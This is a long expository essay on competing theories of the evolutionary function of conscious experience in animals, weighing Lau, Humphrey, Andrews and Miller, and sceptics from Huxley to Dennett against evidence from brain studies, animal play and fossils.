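2. It estimates where each signal comes from, using cues such as how far the signal stands out from the noise, whether it changes with the animal's intentions and how predictable it is.
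3. It sends the belief system a pointer to the signal, along with a mark that means something like "this reflects the world now" or "this comes from inside". A pointer, in computing, is the address of stored information, so the discriminator can refer to the signal without copying it.
4. The belief system uses the pointer to find the signal. If the mark says that the signal reflects the world, the animal becomes strongly inclined to believe it.

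According to the theory, the antelope consciously sees the lion if the discriminator sends a pointer to the signal. Without a pointer, the signal may still affect the antelope's behaviour unconsciously. The antelope can also consciously imagine a lion, because the discriminator can point to a signal and mark it as internal. The mark represents a state of the antelope's own brain, so it is a higher-order representation.

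The inclination to believe is hard to override. People who know that two lines are the same length may still see one as longer, and, as Michel says, no one can reason away a headache. This helps animals survive, just as being unable to switch off thirst does. An antelope that could reason away the sight of a lion would be more likely to be killed.

Lau thinks the brain has a special signal for reality, while Fleming thinks it relies mainly on vividness. In *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) searched two existing sets of brain scans for areas that distinguish seeing from imagining, regardless of the object. They found candidates near the front, top and back of the brain, but describe the work as preparation for a direct test of the two theories.

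### Confidence in the workspace

A signal can come from the world and still be unreliable, as when someone sees a shape in fog. Shea and Frith (2019), in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, argue that a global workspace needs to track the reliability of its inputs to work well. Each system that feeds the workspace may represent many possibilities but sends only its best estimate. Unless the system also sends a measure of confidence, the workspace can't distinguish good estimates from poor ones.

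Suppose the antelope's eyes put the lion 20 metres away and its ears put it 30 metres away. The plain average is 25 metres. But if its eyes are typically wrong by 2 metres and its ears by 4, it should weight each estimate by one divided by the square of its typical error:

(20/4 + 30/16) ÷ (1/4 + 1/16) = 22 metres

Confidence also allows comparisons between things that have no common unit. In Shea and Frith's example, someone considers buying a chocolate bar for a nephew with a nut allergy. They aren't sure the bar is free of nuts, but they are sure they would regret making him ill, so they don't buy it.

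Some evidence suggests that people's brains track confidence without anyone asking them to. Electrodes on the scalp pick up an error signal about a tenth of a second after someone makes a mistake, if the person consciously saw the stimulus. The signal is larger when the person is less confident. People are also worse at judging their own accuracy when they have to manipulate other information in their heads at the same time, which suggests that confidence depends on the workspace.

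Shea and Frith accept that many unconscious signals carry confidence too. The brain automatically combines sight and touch, for example, the way the antelope combined sight and hearing, so confidence alone can't make a signal conscious. They also define consciousness as global availability, which is Block's access consciousness. Their argument therefore gives a good reason for accessible information to carry a measure of confidence, but no reason for it to be felt.

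Confidence also cannot replace a mark of where a signal came from. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) report that confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality.

### The felt pastness of memory

Memories need a different mark, because they represent things that were real but may no longer be there. When you remember putting your keys on the table, you picture the keys and also have a sense that this happened to you in the past. A similar sense would help the antelope. It would run if it mistook a remembered lion for one in front of it, and it would ignore the memory if it thought it had made the lion up. If it recognises the lion as one it met here before, it can approach the water carefully.

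The psychologist Endel Tulving called awareness of one's own existence over time "autonoetic consciousness" and linked it to episodic memory, the memory of particular events. LeDoux adopts Tulving's scheme, which also includes noetic and anoetic consciousness. Noetic consciousness is awareness of facts. For example, you can know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering when you learned it. Anoetic consciousness consists of vague feelings of familiarity or rightness, such as having a word on the tip of your tongue.

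Memories may not be stored with anything that marks them as past. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, a review of brain-imaging studies, describes the view of Marcia Johnson and her colleagues that memories carry no label for their source, so people infer it from cues such as how much sensory detail a memory contains and how much mental effort went into producing it. This would explain why people sometimes remember doing things they only imagined.

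Rats seem to keep track of similar information. The psychologist Jonathon Crystal has argued from experiments that they remember the source and order of events. Order is hard to test because older memories tend to be weaker, so a rat could pick the more recent of two smells by picking the one it remembers more strongly. If it still chooses correctly when the strength of the memory doesn't indicate which smell came later, its brain must have kept information about order. If a rat uses the same information differently depending on how it learned it, its brain must also have kept a record of the source.

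But a rat could use information about source and order without feeling that it was remembering anything, just as a camera records when it took each picture without having any sense of the past. Fitch and colleagues are more hopeful about studying conscious memory in animals. They point out that the hippocampus helps rats and mice with the kind of learning that people can report. People with damage to the hippocampus and the areas around it can't remember new experiences, though they can still learn new skills.

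This makes it more likely that rats' memories work like ours, but LeDoux thinks such evidence stops short of showing that they have conscious experience. He suspects that all mammals may have anoetic feelings, so a place might feel familiar to a rat without the rat reliving its last visit. He links autonoetic consciousness to a region at the front of the brain that humans and the other great apes have but monkeys lack. He admits that this is speculation.

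### Could the marks work without being felt?

The objection that a value signal would work just as well unfelt also applies to these marks. A phone can record whether a picture came from its own camera or the internet and rate how sharp the picture is, but no one thinks the phone sees anything.

Lau and his defenders reply that experience consists in having a signal that one's brain has marked and trusted in the right way. Michel describes Lau's example of a robot with colour sensors, a discriminator and a system for forming beliefs. Unlike a phone that labels its pictures, the robot has beliefs that its signals can influence. If a sensor fired by chance and the discriminator accepted the signal, the robot could report that it knew there was nothing red in front of it but still felt an urge to believe there was. If its sensors responded the same way to red and blue, the two colours would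 be the same to it, whatever anyone told it.

Michel adds quality space theory, a theory of why experiences feel the way they do. It holds that red looks the way it does because of how easily we can tell it from each of the other colours. A robot that could monitor its own sensors to judge whether yellow was more like pink or blue would have something like a point of view on colours.

Lau accepts that some people will still doubt that the robot has experiences, and asks what more plausible alternative they can offer. His theory explains why experience is so convincing and hard to argue with, which a simple label would not. But the lack of a better theory is only weak evidence for his, and a sceptic can accept that the robot has stubborn beliefs while denying that it feels anything. Lau's theory implies that experience evolved as an inseparable part of the mechanism that keeps plans and memories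 apart from perceptions. If the sceptic is right, selection favoured that mechanism for its effects on behaviour, and we still don't know why it comes with experience.

People with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, may provide a test of Lau's theory. Fleming and Dijkstra note that when these people try to imagine something, they can activate similar brain areas to other people, and they do well at tasks that seem to depend on visual memory. Perhaps their visual systems produce normal signals but later brain areas fail to monitor them, as Lau's theory would predict. However, a recent study found subtle differences in the visual signals, so these people may have no normal signals to monitor. Lau's theory would gain much stronger support if researchers found people who reported no image because their brains failed to monitor entirely normal visual signals during imagining.

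## A self to whom sensations matter

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that an antelope's experience is mainly about the antelope itself, rather than about the world, such as whether a lion is real or imagined. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) distinguishes perception, which represents what is out there, from sensation, which represents what is happening to the animal and how the animal feels about it. When the antelope drinks, it perceives that the water is cold, and it also has a sensation of cold on its tongue, which it likes.

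Humphrey thinks only sensation has a felt quality. He thinks people with blindsight have perception without sensation, since they can guess what is in front of them but don't feel that they are the ones seeing it. In his view, animals gained a self when they added sensation to perception.

### From wriggling to feeling

Humphrey starts with human sensations and tries to invent a series of small changes that could have produced them from an animal that felt nothing.

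The series begins with something like an amoeba in an ancient sea. Light falls on it and chemicals stick to it, and it reacts on the spot with a wriggle of acceptance or rejection. Each kind of stimulus causes its own wriggle, so salt makes the animal wriggle "saltily". Later, a central nervous system takes control of these reactions, but they remain reflexes, and the animal keeps no record of what has touched it.

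Once an animal has to plan, it needs a record of what is happening to it. Humphrey thinks it gets one simply by copying the commands for its own reactions. If the command is for the wriggle it makes in response to salt, there must be salt on its skin. This is an efference copy, but the animal uses it in reverse, to infer what it is reacting to and whether that is good or bad.

In time, the animal no longer wants to wriggle whenever red light falls on it, but it still benefits from registering that the light is there and seems menacing. So the commands stop going to the muscles and go instead to the brain's map of the body, where signals from the sense organs arrive. Humphrey calls this change privatisation.

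The commands now change the activity in the map, and that activity leads to new commands, so the brain contains a loop. If the signal loses 20% of its strength on each trip around the loop, about a tenth is left after ten trips. If it gains 20% on each trip, it is about six times as strong after ten, and it keeps growing until the nerve cells can't fire any faster. A loudspeaker howls for the same reason when a microphone is too close to it.

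Humphrey's theory needs feedback more complicated than a howl. Signals take time to go round the loop, so what it does next depends on everything it was doing during the previous trip. Equations with this kind of delay can have very strange solutions. The activity may settle into a pattern that keeps recreating itself, called an attractor. Humphrey thinks such patterns stretch each sensation beyond the instant of the stimulus, so we seem to live in "thick time". He also thinks their odd mathematical properties are why redness and pain seem unlike anything physical.

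Humphrey calls this sequence "something of a try-on", and in an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 311*, he adds that no one has yet seen these patterns in a living brain. The early steps are easier to accept than the last, because a loop can explain how a sensation outlasts its stimulus, but complicated activity need not feel like anything. Humphrey replies that nothing in the brain has to be red, just as nothing in the printed text of *Moby-Dick* is white or shaped like a whale. He thinks he only has to explain why the brain represents its sensations as having such qualities. People who think redness is more than a representation will object that this leaves the hard part unexplained.

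Since a loop either sustains itself or dies away, Humphrey thinks experience is all or nothing and could have appeared within a few hundred generations. Dennett thought it came in degrees. Even if experience switches on suddenly in one brain, it needn't have evolved suddenly, because the first loops might have sustained themselves only briefly, or for only one of the senses.

### What the self is for

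Humphrey thinks that if you could still perceive everything but had no felt sensations, you would lose your sense of self, because nothing would seem to be happening to you. By the same reasoning, the first animals with felt sensations gained a self, and their own lives began to matter to them.

They could also use this self to understand others. Humphrey came to this idea during three months with Dian Fossey's mountain gorillas in Rwanda. The gorillas had plenty of food and no predators except people, so he wondered why they needed such large brains. Then he noticed how much they quarrelled over rank, food and mates. A gorilla that knows what it is like to lose food to a rival can imagine how the rival will feel if it takes the food back. Humphrey calls animals that understand each other like this a "society of selves".

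But an animal might get the same benefits from an unfelt self-model that tracks which body is its own, what condition that body is in and how important it is to keep it alive. If the animal fed into the model what a rival had just seen and lost, it could predict the rival's next move. Humphrey partly concedes this in the interview, saying that beings without felt experience might find another way to understand minds, though he thinks evolution on Earth didn't take that route.

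This reply resembles Robinson and colleagues' point that another molecule might have done DNA's job. But biologists can show that DNA does that job, whereas Humphrey's best evidence that felt sensations create a self is that people with blindsight disown what they see. Block's objection to arguments from blindsight applies to this evidence too, since most of these people have also lost access to what they see.

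It is also unclear what an animal does differently because its life matters to it. An antelope that felt nothing would still avoid lions, because antelopes that avoided them left more calves. Humphrey has suggested that the apparent magic of experience makes people believe they are more than matter, which gives them a reason to live. But he accepts that experience didn't originally have this role, and it is unclear how such a belief would help a mouse.

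### Why warm blood?

Humphrey thinks the global workspace evolved long before felt experience, because a workspace makes animals cleverer and is fairly easy to build. He therefore sorts animals into three classes: those that are unconscious, such as worms and jellyfish; those that have a workspace but feel nothing, such as bees, frogs and octopuses; and those that have both a workspace and feelings, such as dogs, parrots and humans. He suspects that feeling arrived only with warm-blooded animals, about 200 million years ago.

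One reason is that mammals and birds can be active at night, in winter or high on a mountain, whereas a lizard slows down when the sun goes behind a cloud. Humphrey supposes that this bodily independence gave mammals and birds a stronger sense of themselves as individuals.

His other reason is that warmth speeds up nerve cells. Humphrey says that signals travel about 5% faster for each extra degree. Going from 15°C, his figure for a cold-blooded animal, to a mammal's 37°C is a rise of 22 degrees, so the speed increases by a factor of

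1.05²² ≈ 2.9

This agrees with his statement that it nearly tripled. In *Did Warm-Bloodedness Pave the Path to Sentience?*, an excerpt from his book *Sentience*, Humphrey says only that it "more than doubled", which is the result if each degree adds 5% of the original speed (1 + 22 × 0.05 = 2.1). He thinks faster signals and a shorter rest after each firing helped the loops sustain themselves.

Speed does not rise by 5% per degree in every nerve. *Temperature increase significantly enhances nociceptive responses of C-fibers to ATP* reports average speeds for pain fibres in mice of 0.049 metres per second at 20°C and 0.095 at 40°C. This is an increase of about 3.4% per degree, or a factor of 2.1 over Humphrey's temperature range.

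A more serious problem is that nerves sped up long before any animal was warm-blooded. *Oligodendrogenesis in Evolution, Development and Adulthood* reports that jawed vertebrates were the first animals with modern myelin, a fatty sheath that makes nerve fibres conduct much faster. According to *Purifying selection of the lysosomal enzymes arylsulfatase A and beta-galactocerebrosidase*, fibres without myelin reach only about 10 metres per second even when they are over a millimetre thick, while human fibres with myelin can reach 100 metres per second at a fiftieth of that thickness. *Paradoxes in the Ontological Classification of Glia* describes evidence of myelin in a fossil fish at least 360 million years old. If speed started the loops, fish may have had them long before warm-blooded animals did. The delay also depends on the length of the loop, so signals could get round a small, cold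 brain as quickly as a large, warm one.

Humphrey has a better argument in a footnote. If a brain's temperature keeps changing, the delays in its loops will change too, so red might not look the same tomorrow as it did today. A steady brain temperature would therefore give mammals an advantage over lizards, but less of one over deep-sea fish, which live where the temperature hardly changes.

Biologists also disagree about when warm-bloodedness evolved. *Oxygen isotopes suggest elevated thermometabolism within multiple Permo-Triassic therapsid clades* puts its origin in the mammal line more than 250 million years ago. *Reptile-like physiology in Early Jurassic stem-mammals* argues that early relatives of mammals still had a reptile-like physiology less than about 200 million years ago. *Whole‐body endothermy* argues for a single, ancient origin shared by the ancestors of mammals, birds and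 crocodiles.

Humphrey's dividing line also looks odd on the family tree. Miller (2025) points out that an alligator is more closely related to a chicken than to a snake. So if birds and mammals have experience and no living reptile does, either experience evolved twice or several groups of reptiles lost it. In his book, Humphrey says that warm-bloodedness evolved separately in birds and mammals, but in the interview he suggests that experience may go back to a common ancestor. If so, he has to explain why lizards and alligators lost it.

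### Do octopuses play?

Humphrey argues that if experience helped animals survive, it must show in their behaviour. He proposes five questions to ask about any species:

- Does the animal have a strong sense of self, centred on what it senses?
- Does it seek pleasant sensations for their own sake?
- Does it treat itself and others as similar selves, an "I" and a "you"?
- Does it carry a sense of its own identity forward in time?
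- Does it use its own mind to understand what others feel?

Humphrey thinks that chimpanzees, dogs and parrots pass, and that lobsters, lizards and frogs fail. For frogs, he also relies on Helen, a monkey who could reach for food after losing her visual cortex. She used the old visual pathway through the midbrain, as frogs do, so he infers that seeing feels like nothing to a frog either. But a monkey's midbrain evolved alongside a visual cortex, so it may do less on its own than a frog's midbrain, which evolved without one. And even if frogs don't experience what they see, they might still feel pain.

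Octopuses are harder to dismiss because they are so intelligent. Humphrey thinks they have little sense of themselves as individuals, take no interest in other minds and don't seek sensations for pleasure. He thinks that if an octopus were engineered to have experience, the change would make so little difference to its survival that the new genes would soon disappear.

The claim about pleasure is the easiest to check. Humphrey expects young animals with a self to seek out sensations, since they have to find out what it is like to be themselves before they can understand others. Play would be the obvious evidence of this, and he says that octopuses don't play as birds, mice and puppies do.

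Jarmoluk and Pelled (2025) found otherwise in *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides*. They taught nine octopuses to take shrimp out of a test tube. Three learned to unscrew the cap, and all three then played with it. An octopus would let the cap float off in the current, grab it, pull it in and let it go again, more than five times in a row. They did this only after eating the shrimp. Three animals is a very small sample, but researchers have described play in other octopus species too. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* mentions octopuses that push floating objects around with jets of water. It adds that octopuses don't play with one another, which fits Humphrey's view that they have no use for a social self.

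Bumblebees seem to play as well. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, gave 45 bees a clear path to food, with loose wooden balls on one side and fixed balls on the other. Over 18 days, the bees repeatedly left the path to climb onto the loose balls and roll them, though this earned them no food. One bee rolled balls 117 times, according to Queen Mary University of London's *First ever study shows bumble bees play*. Younger bees rolled more balls than older ones. In another experiment, 42 bees learned that a chamber of one colour contained loose balls and a chamber of another colour was empty. When the researchers took the balls away, the bees still preferred the colour of the chamber that had held them.

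This is good evidence that rolling balls rewards bees. Galpayage Dona and colleagues think it supports the idea that bees have pleasant feelings, but Humphrey is unconvinced. A sceptic can say that evolution gave bees an unfelt reward for handling things because they need practice at handling flowers. Chittka and colleagues describe fruit flies that choose to ride a carousel. The proposed explanation, that riding trains the flies' brains to predict the effects of movement, wouldn't require pleasure either.

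The evidence from fish is weaker. *Gills Just Want to Have Fun* describes three cichlids that kept knocking over self-righting thermometers. It also reports tests of fish with laser pointers, but according to the paper, finding out what motivated them would take more detailed experiments.

Humphrey can't dismiss this play as unfelt and still count play as a sign of feeling in dogs. If similar behaviour can occur without feeling, puppies' play is weaker evidence for his theory than he supposes. If it can't, octopuses and perhaps bees have experience without warm blood. He could say that their experience evolved separately, which would be consistent with his date for its origin in mammals and birds but not with his claim that other animals feel nothing. The answers to his other four questions still support feeling in dogs and parrots more than in octopuses, but the questions also favour animals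 whose social lives resemble ours.

### Company before self

Humphrey thinks octopuses have no use for experience, partly because their social lives are simple. Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, also think experience evolved for social life, but place its origin in the Cambrian, more than 300 million years before Humphrey does.

Animals lived in groups even before the Cambrian. They moved slowly or not at all and reacted directly to their surroundings, so they could stay together without predicting what their neighbours would do. Once animals had muscles, better eyes and more flexible behaviour, one might dart after prey or respond to something it remembered, for reasons its neighbours couldn't see. This put groups in danger of breaking up at a time when new predators were making group living more valuable.

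Andrews and Miller propose that feelings kept the groups together. An animal that felt bad when it lost its companions would go back to them. It would also pay close attention to them, and so learn to predict what they would do. In Humphrey's account, animals first feel their own sensations and then imagine what others feel. Andrews and Miller think consciousness was about others first and turned towards the self later, possibly much later. Their account implies that a fish that has lost its shoal would feel distress, while Humphrey's implies that it would feel nothing.

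If they are right, isolation should be among the worst things an animal can feel. They cite Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1960s, in which infant monkeys preferred a soft artificial mother without milk to a wire one with milk. Hamsters push heavy doors to reach company, and rats choose company over chocolate. In one experiment, trout put up with increasingly strong electric shocks to get near another fish, but goldfish did not.

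Andrews and Miller conclude that animals widely prefer physical pain to social pain. Most of their examples don't test this, because going without chocolate, for example, isn't painful, and the most direct test gave opposite results in two species of fish. Like the trade-offs in crabs and bees, these choices show how much an animal wants something, but not whether it feels anything. Andrews and Miller also presume that consciousness is widespread among living animals and infer that it must be old, but Humphrey denies that it is widespread.

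An unfelt signal might also have kept the groups together. Andrews and Miller suggest that trilobites may have gathered by following chemical cues. They argue that simple attraction was no longer enough once behaviour became flexible, because animals had to care about their companions to learn from them. But a brain could learn from an unfelt signal that rose whenever companions moved away. Andrews and Miller suggest that brains may have acquired a spare copy of the circuit that corrects for an animal's own movements, and that selection kept it because the awareness it produced was socially useful, but they don't say how the first feeling arose.

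They propose two tests of their theory. Social cues should hold an animal's attention better than other cues, even in solitary species. Animals should also tend to mistake moving objects for living things, as Darwin thought his dog did when the wind moved a parasol. These results would support the idea that brains evolved to prioritize company, but an animal could pass both tests without minding being alone.

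## The view that experience has no function of its own

A sceptic can describe an unfelt signal that would perform each function proposed for experience, whether weighing needs, checking what is real or keeping a shoal together. This may be because experience has no function of its own. Several well-known sceptics have said something like this, but they disagree about what experience is and whether it has any effects, so an argument against one may not apply to the others.

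### Four sceptical claims

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley thought that animals are conscious but that their consciousness makes no difference to what they do. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), he compares their consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which doesn't help drive the engine. Epiphenomenalism, as philosophers call this view, holds that the brain causes experience but experience causes nothing. On this view, an antelope's nerve cells make it run and feel dread, but the dread doesn't move its legs. Huxley thought the same was true of people, so that when you decide to raise your arm, the feeling of deciding is only a sign of the brain state that raises the arm.

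Huxley's evidence came from animals and people that seemed to act without consciousness. A frog that has lost the front of its brain still swims, avoids a book in its path and croaks whenever someone strokes a certain part of its back. He also describes a former sergeant with a brain injury, who had attacks that lasted 15 to 30 hours. During an attack the sergeant didn't react to pins or electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water, but he could still dress, smoke and write. Once, while he was writing a letter, someone kept pulling away the top sheet, and he carried on at the same place on the next one. After signing the last sheet, which was otherwise blank, he went back over it and added corrections where the missing words would have been.

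Huxley admits that he can't prove the sergeant was unconscious. Even if he was, the case does not show that consciousness is useless, because the sergeant did badly without it and couldn't find his tobacco pouch when someone held it in front of his eyes. The injury might have taken away both his experience and his access to what he saw, and Block found that arguments from blindsight confuse these two losses. The frog is no better as evidence, because Huxley only assumed that the damaged frog was unconscious. The psychologist William James pointed out that Huxley reasoned from this assumption to the conclusion that human intelligence doesn't need consciousness, while other writers started from conscious humans and concluded that even a spinal cord must be a little conscious.

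The mathematician William Clifford had a better argument for this view. An unbroken chain of physical events connects the light that enters the antelope's eye to the movement of its legs. Each event is enough to cause the next, which leaves nothing for a feeling to cause. Clifford compared the idea that a feeling moves the body to the idea that only the friendship between the stoker and the guard holds the two halves of a train together. James replies in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that we don't understand how physical things cause one another either. That is a fair answer to people who merely find mental causes hard to imagine, but it doesn't show that Clifford's chain is incomplete. To reject his conclusion, one has to find a gap in the chain or say that the feeling is itself one of the physical events in it.

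In *Consciousness and its function*, the philosopher David Rosenthal (2008) makes a narrower claim. He accepts that being conscious, and being conscious of particular things, are both crucial, but doubts that we gain much more when our own mental states are conscious. On his theory, a state is conscious only if its owner is aware of being in it, so the antelope could see the grass move and run away without its seeing being a conscious state. He applies this argument to thoughts and desires, which he thinks became conscious in people because of other useful developments, some of them involving language. The argument depends on his theory, because someone who thinks that being conscious of the grass is already an experience can agree that it is useful and conclude that experience is too.

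Robinson and colleagues suggest that experience may be a byproduct of useful traits, or an accident, and that selection may never have favoured it for its own effects. It could still have effects, just as the sound of the heartbeat is a byproduct that a doctor can use to find a faulty valve. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, notes that experience could have begun as a byproduct and acquired a function later, but only if it had effects. Huxley's whistle blurs the difference between being a byproduct and having no effects, because a real whistle uses up steam and frightens cows off the line.

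Dennett's position is nearly the opposite of Huxley's, although the two sound similar. Dennett denied that experience involves an extra felt property, so he saw nothing extra that needed a function. *The Evolutionary Function of Consciousness and Fregean Representationalism* (Turzynski, 2017) describes what he called a "zimbo", a zombie that also has mental states about its own mental states. It could notice that it was in pain, worry about the pain and insist that it was conscious. Dennett concluded that it would be conscious, because he thought consciousness consists only of these abilities. The title of his 2011 paper with Michael Cohen, *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, summarizes this view. If he was right, experience has whatever functions those abilities have and adds nothing to them, just as good health adds nothing to a body whose organs all work well.

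### When an unfelt mechanism is a good objection

These sceptics can all respond to any proposed function of experience by describing a mechanism that performs the same task without experience. How much this proves depends on what their opponents have claimed.

One system that does a task without experience, whatever it is made of, is enough to refute the claim that the task requires experience. A few lines of code can pick the patch with both food and shelter, so that choice doesn't require feeling. But a computer proves little against the narrower claim that animals on Earth use experience for the task. A sceptic of that claim needs evidence about animals. The worm that weighs food against danger with three nerve cells is good evidence, because researchers have traced the circuit. A hypothetical circuit is weaker evidence, especially if it would take more energy to run.

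Sometimes the sceptic is only repeating the zombie argument. Suppose the sceptic describes an unfelt alarm that makes an antelope pull its leg away from a thorn. This is easy to accept, but pain also holds the antelope's attention, puts it off its food, makes it protect the leg for days and teaches it to avoid thorns. The sceptic can add an unfelt version of each effect until the mechanism does everything that pain does. The only remaining reason to call the mechanism unfelt is that the sceptic has said so, and anyone who thinks zombies are impossible can reject that claim.

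Forti (2025) generalizes the challenge in *What is consciousness and what it is for*, arguing that even if some computation in the brain produced experience, the function would belong to the computation and the experience would be a side effect. Forti therefore thinks that experience can have a function only if it does something that isn't computation. But this argument assumes that the computation and the experience are distinct. If they are identical, as some workspace theorists think, then the experience has all the effects that the computation has.

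In *How to Live in the Moment*, De Weerd and Dung (2025) make a fair challenge to the philosopher Walter Veit, who thinks that experience evolved to deal with "pathological complexity", roughly the difficulty an animal faces in choosing among all the actions open to it over its life. Like Cabanac, Veit thinks that animals solve this problem by comparing how good or bad their options feel. De Weerd and Dung reply that this gives a function to valence, but that Veit still has to show why valence should be felt. Veit accepts that an unconscious system could do the job but thinks that feelings do it more efficiently. They answer that he has no evidence for this.

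They say what evidence would change their minds, so they are not assuming that zombies are possible. For example, it would help change their minds to find that a brain mechanism for handling such choices works differently when people perceive a stimulus consciously than when they process it unconsciously.

### James on pleasure and pain

James (1879) thought the best evidence against Huxley was the way pleasure and pain match what is good and bad for us. *Are We Automata?* lists harms that feel bad: hunger, suffocation, thirst, lack of sleep, overwork, burns, wounds, inflammation and poisoning. Eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. Natural selection can explain this match if feelings affect behaviour. James says an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and live for only four or five minutes. But if feelings do nothing, an animal could find burns delightful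 and breathing agonising and still behave sensibly, so selection could not eliminate such an animal.

James thinks the exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, involve things that are not vital or that few of our ancestors encountered. He cites the physiologist Adolf Fick's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would either hate it or have evolved to drink it safely.

The match between what is harmful and what feels bad looks like more than luck. If a separate coin toss had decided whether each of James's nine harms felt good or bad, the chance that all nine would feel bad would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512.

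The obvious answer is that the underlying brain states cause the behaviour. Selection favoured brain states that make animals escape from fire and struggle for air. If a law of nature makes every brain state of this kind feel bad, then burns and suffocation will both feel bad, even if the feelings have no effect. That one law would explain why all nine harms feel bad, without nine separate coincidences.

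James considers an answer like this. Breathing causes hardly any feeling until something blocks it, and then it causes agony. Huxley's side could propose a law that blocking a nervous process always feels bad, so the agony is only a symptom of the blockage. James replies that this law may hold for old habits such as breathing but not for new or hesitant actions, and that hunger doesn't come from blocked movement. He adds that breathing may have become automatic under the guidance of feeling, over many generations. This suggestion fits his belief that animals inherit the habits their parents acquire, which few biologists now accept. His other replies work only against the law he considers, and Huxley's side could propose a broader one.

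But a broader law only reduces the coincidence, because it still has to link escape with bad feelings rather than good ones. On Huxley's view, the opposite law would have produced exactly the same behaviour, so the link has to be luck, or at least something that natural selection can't explain. Huxley's defenders might say that a feeling an animal sought out couldn't count as agony. That removes the luck, but it defines agony partly by its effects on behaviour, and Huxley thought it had none.

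If the badness of pain is the same thing as the brain state that drives the animal away, then the feeling also drives the animal away, and there is no coincidence to explain. James's argument therefore counts against Huxley but not against Dennett or anyone else who thinks experience is an inseparable part of a useful process. It also applies only to feelings that are good or bad. If ripe berries had always looked blue to us and the sky had always looked red, nothing would seem out of place, so the argument does not show that the look of red has any effect.

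### Mikhalevich's three problems

Even if feelings have effects, natural selection may not have favoured them for those effects. Mikhalevich describes three problems for anyone trying to show that it did.

One problem is the habit of assuming that every interesting trait must be an adaptation. Biologists have some reason to assume this about complex traits that need many resources, such as eyes, because such traits are unlikely to arise and persist unless they are useful. But no one has shown that experience is complex or needs many resources. It may seem complex only because theories about it are, or because people value their own minds highly. Mikhalevich thinks researchers should ask how experience evolved rather than what its adaptive function is.

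Byproduct explanations are hard to establish, although some biologists regard them as giving up. Mikhalevich takes this point from the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who defended a byproduct explanation of the female orgasm. A biologist who calls experience a byproduct has to name the trait that selection favoured, explain why it was useful and show how its development brings experience with it. No one has done this. Another difficulty, described in the Open University course, is that scientists usually explain a mental state by finding the brain state that plays its role, and they can't do that for a state that has no role.

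Experience is also hard to measure. Biologists who want to know what a trait is for usually compare species that have it with species that don't, but there is no agreed test for experience in animals, and theorists still disagree about what they are trying to measure. Some researchers hope to improve the theories and the tests together. Physicists did this with temperature, using early thermometers to refine the concept and the refined concept to build better thermometers. But they could start from the feeling that boiling water is hotter than ice, and researchers have no such direct sense of what a crab feels.

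The last problem is deciding what counts as one trait. Suppose every bird's feathers were blue because of some quirk of development. Every wing would then be blue, but the blueness would not be part of the adaptation for flight, because birds with red feathers would fly just as well. Mikhalevich argues that experience might be related to valence in the same way. Even if every signal of good or bad were felt, the feeling might add nothing to the signal's usefulness.

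If valence and experience are separate, valence might cause experience, which would then be a byproduct. Alternatively, experience might cause valence or help it to guide choices, in which case selection could have favoured both. Experience might also have started as a byproduct and later become useful. Showing that valence is an adaptation does not settle which is true.

The feather test is harder to apply to experience than to wings. We know that colour doesn't matter to flight because birds of many colours fly. To run the same test on thirst, we would need an antelope whose thirst was unfelt but otherwise normal, and the two sides disagree about whether such an animal would still drink at the right times.

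### Arguing in a circle

The measurement problem can lead researchers into circular reasoning. Suppose a biologist thinks that experience evolved to help animals weigh competing needs. Bees weigh sugar against heat, and crabs weigh a good shell against electric shocks, so the biologist counts both as conscious. The biologist then notices that all the animals counted as conscious can weigh competing needs, and takes this as support for the theory, even though that ability was the reason for counting them as conscious.

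Ginsburg and Jablonka, Grinde, and Humphrey give very different dates for the origin of experience, largely because they disagree about what experience does or requires. De Weerd and Dung point out that a theorist who derives a date from a theory can't then use the date as evidence for it. The date would support the theory only if someone had reached it without relying on the theory.

They doubt that the past can provide such independent evidence. A fossil skull can show that part of a brain grew larger, but we can learn about experience from this only if we already know how that part relates to experience. Stone tools raise the same difficulty. Asking what advantage experience would have brought doesn't help either, because the answer depends on what experience does.

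Veit argues that some animals before the Cambrian had complex senses and movements but died out because they couldn't evaluate their options well enough. He also says that an animal with rich conscious senses but no feelings of good or bad would count against his theory. De Weerd and Dung reply that an animal with rich senses might not be conscious at all, and that we couldn't tell from its body plan whether it was.

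Veit, in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, calls this a straw man. He says that biologists who study the evolution of the eye use everything they know about human eyes, and no one accuses them of abandoning Darwin. He wants to use experiments on people too, but he thinks a science built mainly on people will mistake what is special about human experience for what is basic to all experience. He also thinks evidence from people becomes less reliable the more distantly an animal is related to us.

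Veit is right that evolutionary arguments don't have to stand alone, and this removes much of the disagreement. His comparison with eyes is less helpful. Biologists can see which animals have eyes and test what those eyes detect, so they have many species to compare before they ask why eyes evolved. Only humans can tell us that they have experience.

Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, suggest assuming that experience has a function, because this gives researchers something to test. One possibility they discuss comes from the ornithologist Richard Prum, who thinks that female birds choose mates for their beauty. If so, the females' enjoyment may have shaped the males' dances and feathers. Assuming a function is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but it is not evidence for them. Females that preferred long tails without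 feeling anything would have the same effect on the evolution of tails as females that enjoyed looking at them.

### What evolution can still teach us

De Weerd and Dung think evolutionary evidence can help researchers decide where to look next, once experiments on living people and animals have provided a starting point. For example, if arthropods turn out to be conscious, velvet worms are worth studying because they are among arthropods' closest relatives. And if a species has conscious relatives on both earlier and later branches of the family tree, it is probably conscious too.

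Fossils can then help date the origin of experience and later changes in it. Some Cambrian arthropods had brains much like those of living ones, so if crabs and spiders are conscious, arthropod experience may be more than 500 million years old. Casts of the insides of fossil skulls show that brains grew larger when the first mammals evolved, which may mean that experience changed then too. Fossils can also count against a theory. For example, the claim that experience changed greatly 200 million years ago would be weaker if fossils showed no change in brains or behaviour from that time.

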